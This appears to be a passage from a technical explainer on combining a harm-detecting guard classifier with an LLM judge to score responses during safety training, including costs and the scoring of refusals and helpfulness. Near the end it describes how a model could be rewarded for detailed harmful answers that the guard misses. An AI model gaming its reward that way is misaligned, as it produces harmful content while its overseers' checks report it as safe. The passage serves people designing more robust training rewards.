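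Retraining the guard on fresh responses can help, but if the judge labels only the doubtful ones, the new training data contains no direct corrections of confident misses. Rajput and colleagues simulated a related process in which a simple classifier learned only from the mistakes that a verifier caught. The rate of errors the verifier missed fell from 33% to 25% and then levelled off. Adding random checks on 40% of the cases lowered it only to 22%, because most checks fell on cases that the verifier already handled well. These percentages depend on the simulation's design, but they suggest that a small random sample will correct confident misses slowly. Once checks have found some of these misses, a developer could look for similar responses and have those labelled too.

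### Giving each scorer a different job

The two scorers can also measure different things. The guard scores harm, while the judge scores whether the model being trained refused a reasonable request and how useful its answer was. This rewards the model for answering harmless prompts.

The guard may be able to detect refusals without the judge. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters detected refusals with an F1 of 90.3, and the eight-billion-parameter version was hardly better, at 90.7. In the Jev study, gpt-4o-mini did poorly on doubtful refusals, so a general judge isn't necessarily more reliable. Helpfulness is harder for a guard to assess, because it depends on what the user wanted and whether the answer is correct.

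If 40% of the prompts are harmful, as in Lee and colleagues' pool, and the judge scores only the responses to the other 60%, the run costs about \$653 with Opus 5.5, the same as a cascade with 60% referral. With Haiku 5.5, it costs \$24. The program can save a little more by not calling the judge for responses the guard has already marked unsafe.

Adding helpfulness to the reward on harmful prompts can give the model more incentive to write harmful responses that the guard misses. With a guard alone, a harmful response that the guard passes gets a reward of 1, the same as a safe response. In the earlier invented example of Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward, the detailed harmful answer had a helpfulness score of 6 and the safe answer had 2. If the guard misses the harm, the harmful answer's reward is four points higher, so the model has a strong incentive to write more answers like it.

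One way to avoid this is to reward helpfulness only on borderline and ordinary prompts, as Lee and colleagues did. This requires reliable prompt labels, since the model would be rewarded for complying with a harmful request labelled as ordinary. Another is to have the judge reward only safe help, such as advice on recognising a phishing email when the user has asked for one. The judge then has to distinguish safe help from harmful help, which is part of the guard's job, and it uses more compute because it must also read the responses to harmful prompts.
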